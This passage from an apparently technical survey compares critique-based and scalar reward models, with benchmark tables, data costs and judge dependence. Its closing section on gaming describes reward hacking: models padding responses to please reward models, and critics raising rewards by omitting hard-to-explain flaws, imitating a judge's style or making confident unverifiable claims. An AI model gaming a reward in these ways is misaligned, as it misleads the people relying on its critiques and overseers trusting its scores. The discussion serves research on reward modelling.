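If learning to rank critiques builds a general sense of quality, critics trained on critique pairs should also get better at choosing between responses. Yu and colleagues tested their critics on RewardBench, although none of their training had asked the critics to choose between two responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each critic picked the better response:

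| Critic | Before training | Direct preferences between critiques | RCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 59.5 | 55.8 | 67.1 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 62.0 | 64.9 | 68.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 69.7 | 65.6 | 77.6 |
| Auto-J-13B | 61.9 | 64.2 | 67.3 |
| UltraCM-13B | 67.8 | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| Average | 64.2 | 64.3 | 70.4 |

RCO, which rewards critiques for the revisions they lead to, improved all five critics. After RCO, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 slightly outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version without RCO (77.1). Yu and colleagues suggest that learning to critique may develop a general ability to judge preferences.

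Training on critique pairs doesn't support that idea, because it made two of the five critics worse and left the average unchanged. A narrower explanation is that RCO's rewards give the critic information about which responses are better, because they come from a strong model comparing revised responses with the originals. With direct preferences, the same strong model compared only critiques. The two methods also use different losses, so the experiment isn't conclusive, but it gives no reason to expect that critique pairs alone will produce a good judge of responses.

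Even the best of these critics scores far below a dedicated response reward model on RewardBench. Qin and colleagues list a score of 93.1 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which has about as many parameters as the best RCO critic.

Skill at judging responses doesn't guarantee useful critiques either. *CompassJudger-2* (2025) introduces a judge and tests whether its critiques help other models revise their answers. All of the models improved with its critiques, but their answers often got worse with critiques from a different judge, RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B.

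### Giving the reward model a critique to read

A larger body of work uses critiques to improve response reward models. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had language models critique each response, then appended the critique to the response before training the reward model. The reward model then compares two responses, each followed by its own critique. They found that good critiques made the reward models more accurate and reduced the number of pairs needed.

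In other designs, the reward model writes the critique itself. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (2024), Ankner, Paul and colleagues train a model to critique a response, then score it using the critique. Critic-RM, from *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (2024), keeps self-written critiques that agree with human preferences and trains the model both to write critiques and to score responses. Critic-RM was 3.7% to 7.3% more accurate than standard reward models and language models acting as judges.

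*MM-RLHF* (2025) applies the idea to models that handle images as well as text. One output layer learns to write critiques like those of human annotators, and another scores the response given the critique. The total loss is the sum of the critique-writing loss and the scoring loss. During training, the scoring layer receives the human critique instead of the model's own, so that poor early critiques don't degrade its training. After training, it receives the model's critique, which may contain errors that were absent from its training data.

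These methods support the use of critiques in reward modelling, but they aren't evidence for training on critique pairs. The difference is visible in what the loss compares. With critiques as extra input, it depends on

r(request, response 1, critique of response 1) − r(request, response 2, critique of response 2).

With critique pairs, it depends on

r(request, response, critique A) − r(request, response, critique B).

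In the first formula, both the response and the critique change, and the label indicates only which response is better. The model can lower its loss by learning that favorable critiques usually accompany better responses. It would then probably assign the faulty Moon response a higher reward with a critique that calls every sentence accurate than with critique A, which correctly reports two errors. If used to rank critiques, it would favor lenient ones. Nobody seems to have measured this, but it follows from what the model is trained to predict, and it suggests that a reward model that reads critiques can't simply replace a critique reward model.

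### Numbers or written judgments in 2026

Developers who want to score responses now choose mainly between scalar reward models, which output only a number, and judges that write a critique first. Comparing the two gives some evidence of how much critiques add, although neither has to be trained on pairs of critiques.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares both kinds on seven benchmarks. These are some of the averages:

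| Model | Kind | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 68.7% |
| Judge trained with human critiques, 7B | Written | 63.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 71.8% |
| Judge trained with human critiques, 32B | Written | 73.0% |
| GPT-5, without special training | Written | 74.6% |

Among small models, the scalar model was clearly better. Among larger ones, the 32-billion-parameter judge slightly outperformed a scalar model more than twice its size. The team concludes that written judgments benefit more from scale. The models also differ in training data and base model, so the table can't isolate the effect of writing a critique.

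Which model scores higher can also depend on the benchmark. Qin and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 76.4 on four benchmarks when it wrote eight critiques and compared them, while the Skywork model averaged 73.5. Skywork scored higher on RewardBench, 93.1 to 86.7, but lower on the other three.

Scalar models have a clearer advantage in consistency. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward model setups on whether they adapt to what a user wants. Each test item has four responses in different styles, with requests written to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one request is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation that suits teenagers at a safety workshop. Each request comes in three wordings, and a model counts as consistent only if it ranks all four responses in the same order for all three.

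| Model | Correct pairs | Best of four | Consistent rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The scalar model was as accurate as Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters, and gave the same ranking more than three times as often. Qwen3-235B was a general model following instructions, so a model trained as a judge might be more consistent. Four responses can also appear in 24 different orders, so a complete ranking can easily change.

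This favors a separate reward model for critiques over asking a language model to rank several at once. A critic in training receives a reward for each critique it writes, and rewards that change with small differences in wording would add noise. Zhou and Li tested only responses, so whether the same gap exists for critiques is unknown.

### What the training data cost

Both kinds of reward model take about the same amount of compute to run. Each processes its input once and outputs a number, although a critique reward model's input is longer. They differ in the resources needed to make their training pairs.

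Lan and colleagues paid $9,180 for OpenAI's models and about $126 for Claude, or $0.29 for each of their 32,100 responses. They compare this with an earlier project's figure of $8 for a critique written by a person. This comparison makes MultiCritique look somewhat cheaper than it is, because the $0.29 leaves out the cost of running open models. The revision check alone requires 64 rewrites per pair, or about 1.26 million for the pairs that passed. Dividing the same bill by the 19,700 final pairs gives $0.47 per pair, though the bill also covered the imitation data. The $8 is also the price of writing a critique, whereas labeling a critique pair requires a person to compare two existing critiques, which can take less time or more, depending on how hard the response is to check.

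Feedback on responses can be much cheaper. Lan and colleagues estimate that two datasets made with GPT-4, UltraFeedback and Feedback-Collection, cost between $1,915 and $3,758 for 100,000 to 257,000 samples, which is less than four cents each. A MultiCritique sample costs at least seven times as much, but it also contains more, including several critiques and a check of every critique unit. In imitation training, 3,000 MultiCritique samples (about $890) produced a better critic than either of the larger datasets. The team didn't run a similar test with fewer critique pairs, so it's unclear how many of the 19,700 pairs the reward model needed.

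Response pairs can also come from sources that cost almost nothing, such as the StackExchange votes in *WorldPM*. Critiques rarely come with votes, and votes on a critique might not reflect its accuracy.

RCO avoids labeling critiques, but its full procedure requires 40 judgments of revisions for every response. Yu and colleagues also tried two critiques with one revision each, which takes only four judgments. The resulting critics were slightly worse than those from the full procedure but better than those trained on direct preferences.

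Judges that write critiques can require extra computation during training or when giving a verdict. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, scoring critiques made each training step 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for the 32-billion-parameter one, even with much of the scoring running in parallel. *EnGRICH* uses its checklist models only during training, so the finished judge runs alone. Qin and colleagues' full procedure generates eight critiques and seven comparisons for one verdict, a total of 15 texts.

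### How much each depends on a strong judge

Labeling a critique is usually harder than labeling a response, because the judge has to know what is wrong with the response and then decide whether the critique describes it correctly. Language models had trouble with this in the studies of tutoring and human critiques. To label responses, a developer can often use tests, known answers or human votes instead.

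MultiCritique relies on GPT-4 at nearly every step. Lan and colleagues measured part of this dependence by removing GPT-4's task descriptions, criteria and reference responses from the imitation data. The average rating of the resulting critiques fell from 5.71 to 5.12, and the share of correct revisions in mathematics and code fell from 19.33% to 13.86%.

The choice of critic mattered less. In another experiment, the team trained critics on critiques from each of the four models separately. GPT-4's critiques led to a rating of 5.07, and those from the much smaller InternLM2-20B led to 4.84. Merged critiques led to 5.17. A developer with a limited budget might therefore save money on the critics and spend it on the judge. But these experiments tested imitation, and nobody has repeated them for the reward model.

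Relying on a strong judge for labels also limits which critics can benefit. In preliminary tests, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gained little from the MultiCritique data, and Lan and colleagues attribute this to the model already outperforming GPT-4 on both of their benchmarks. Much stronger judges exist today, but the same problem arises whenever the critic is about as capable as the model that labels its training data. Response reward models face it too, except where tests or people can supply the labels.

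### How each reward can be gamed

During reinforcement learning, a model tends to exploit whatever the reward overvalues. With a response reward model, it usually learns to write longer or more polished responses that are no more accurate. Better critiques may reduce this problem when the reward comes from a judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained one language model against a judge that learned from human critiques and another against a judge that learned only from verdicts. On Arena-Hard-V2.0, a set of difficult requests, four other models preferred the first model's responses 52.3% of the time and the second's 39.4%. The first model's responses were also shorter during training.

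The judges' wording suggests the reason. The verdict-only judge more often used general praise such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "engaging", while the other judge more often used "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated". A judge that rewards comprehensiveness in general is more likely to favor a response with extra text.

A critique reward model can be exploited in other ways. The critic can't raise its reward by changing the response, but it can by changing what it claims about the response. Under MultiCritique's totals, it can do this by omitting flaws that are hard to explain or by imitating the style of GPT-4's merged critiques. It can also make confident claims that the reward model lacks the knowledge to check. The revision check removes some of the pairs that would teach these behaviors, but it also favors critiques that request changes that the response reward model overrates.

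MultiCritique's reward model may also score critiques from the 7-billion-parameter critic in training inaccurately. None of the critiques it learns from come from that critic, and Lan and colleagues train it only once, before reinforcement learning begins. The fixed version of MetaRM lost accuracy in a similar situation. One remedy would be to collect new pairs from the critic partway through training and run them through the same labeling and revision check, though this would add work.
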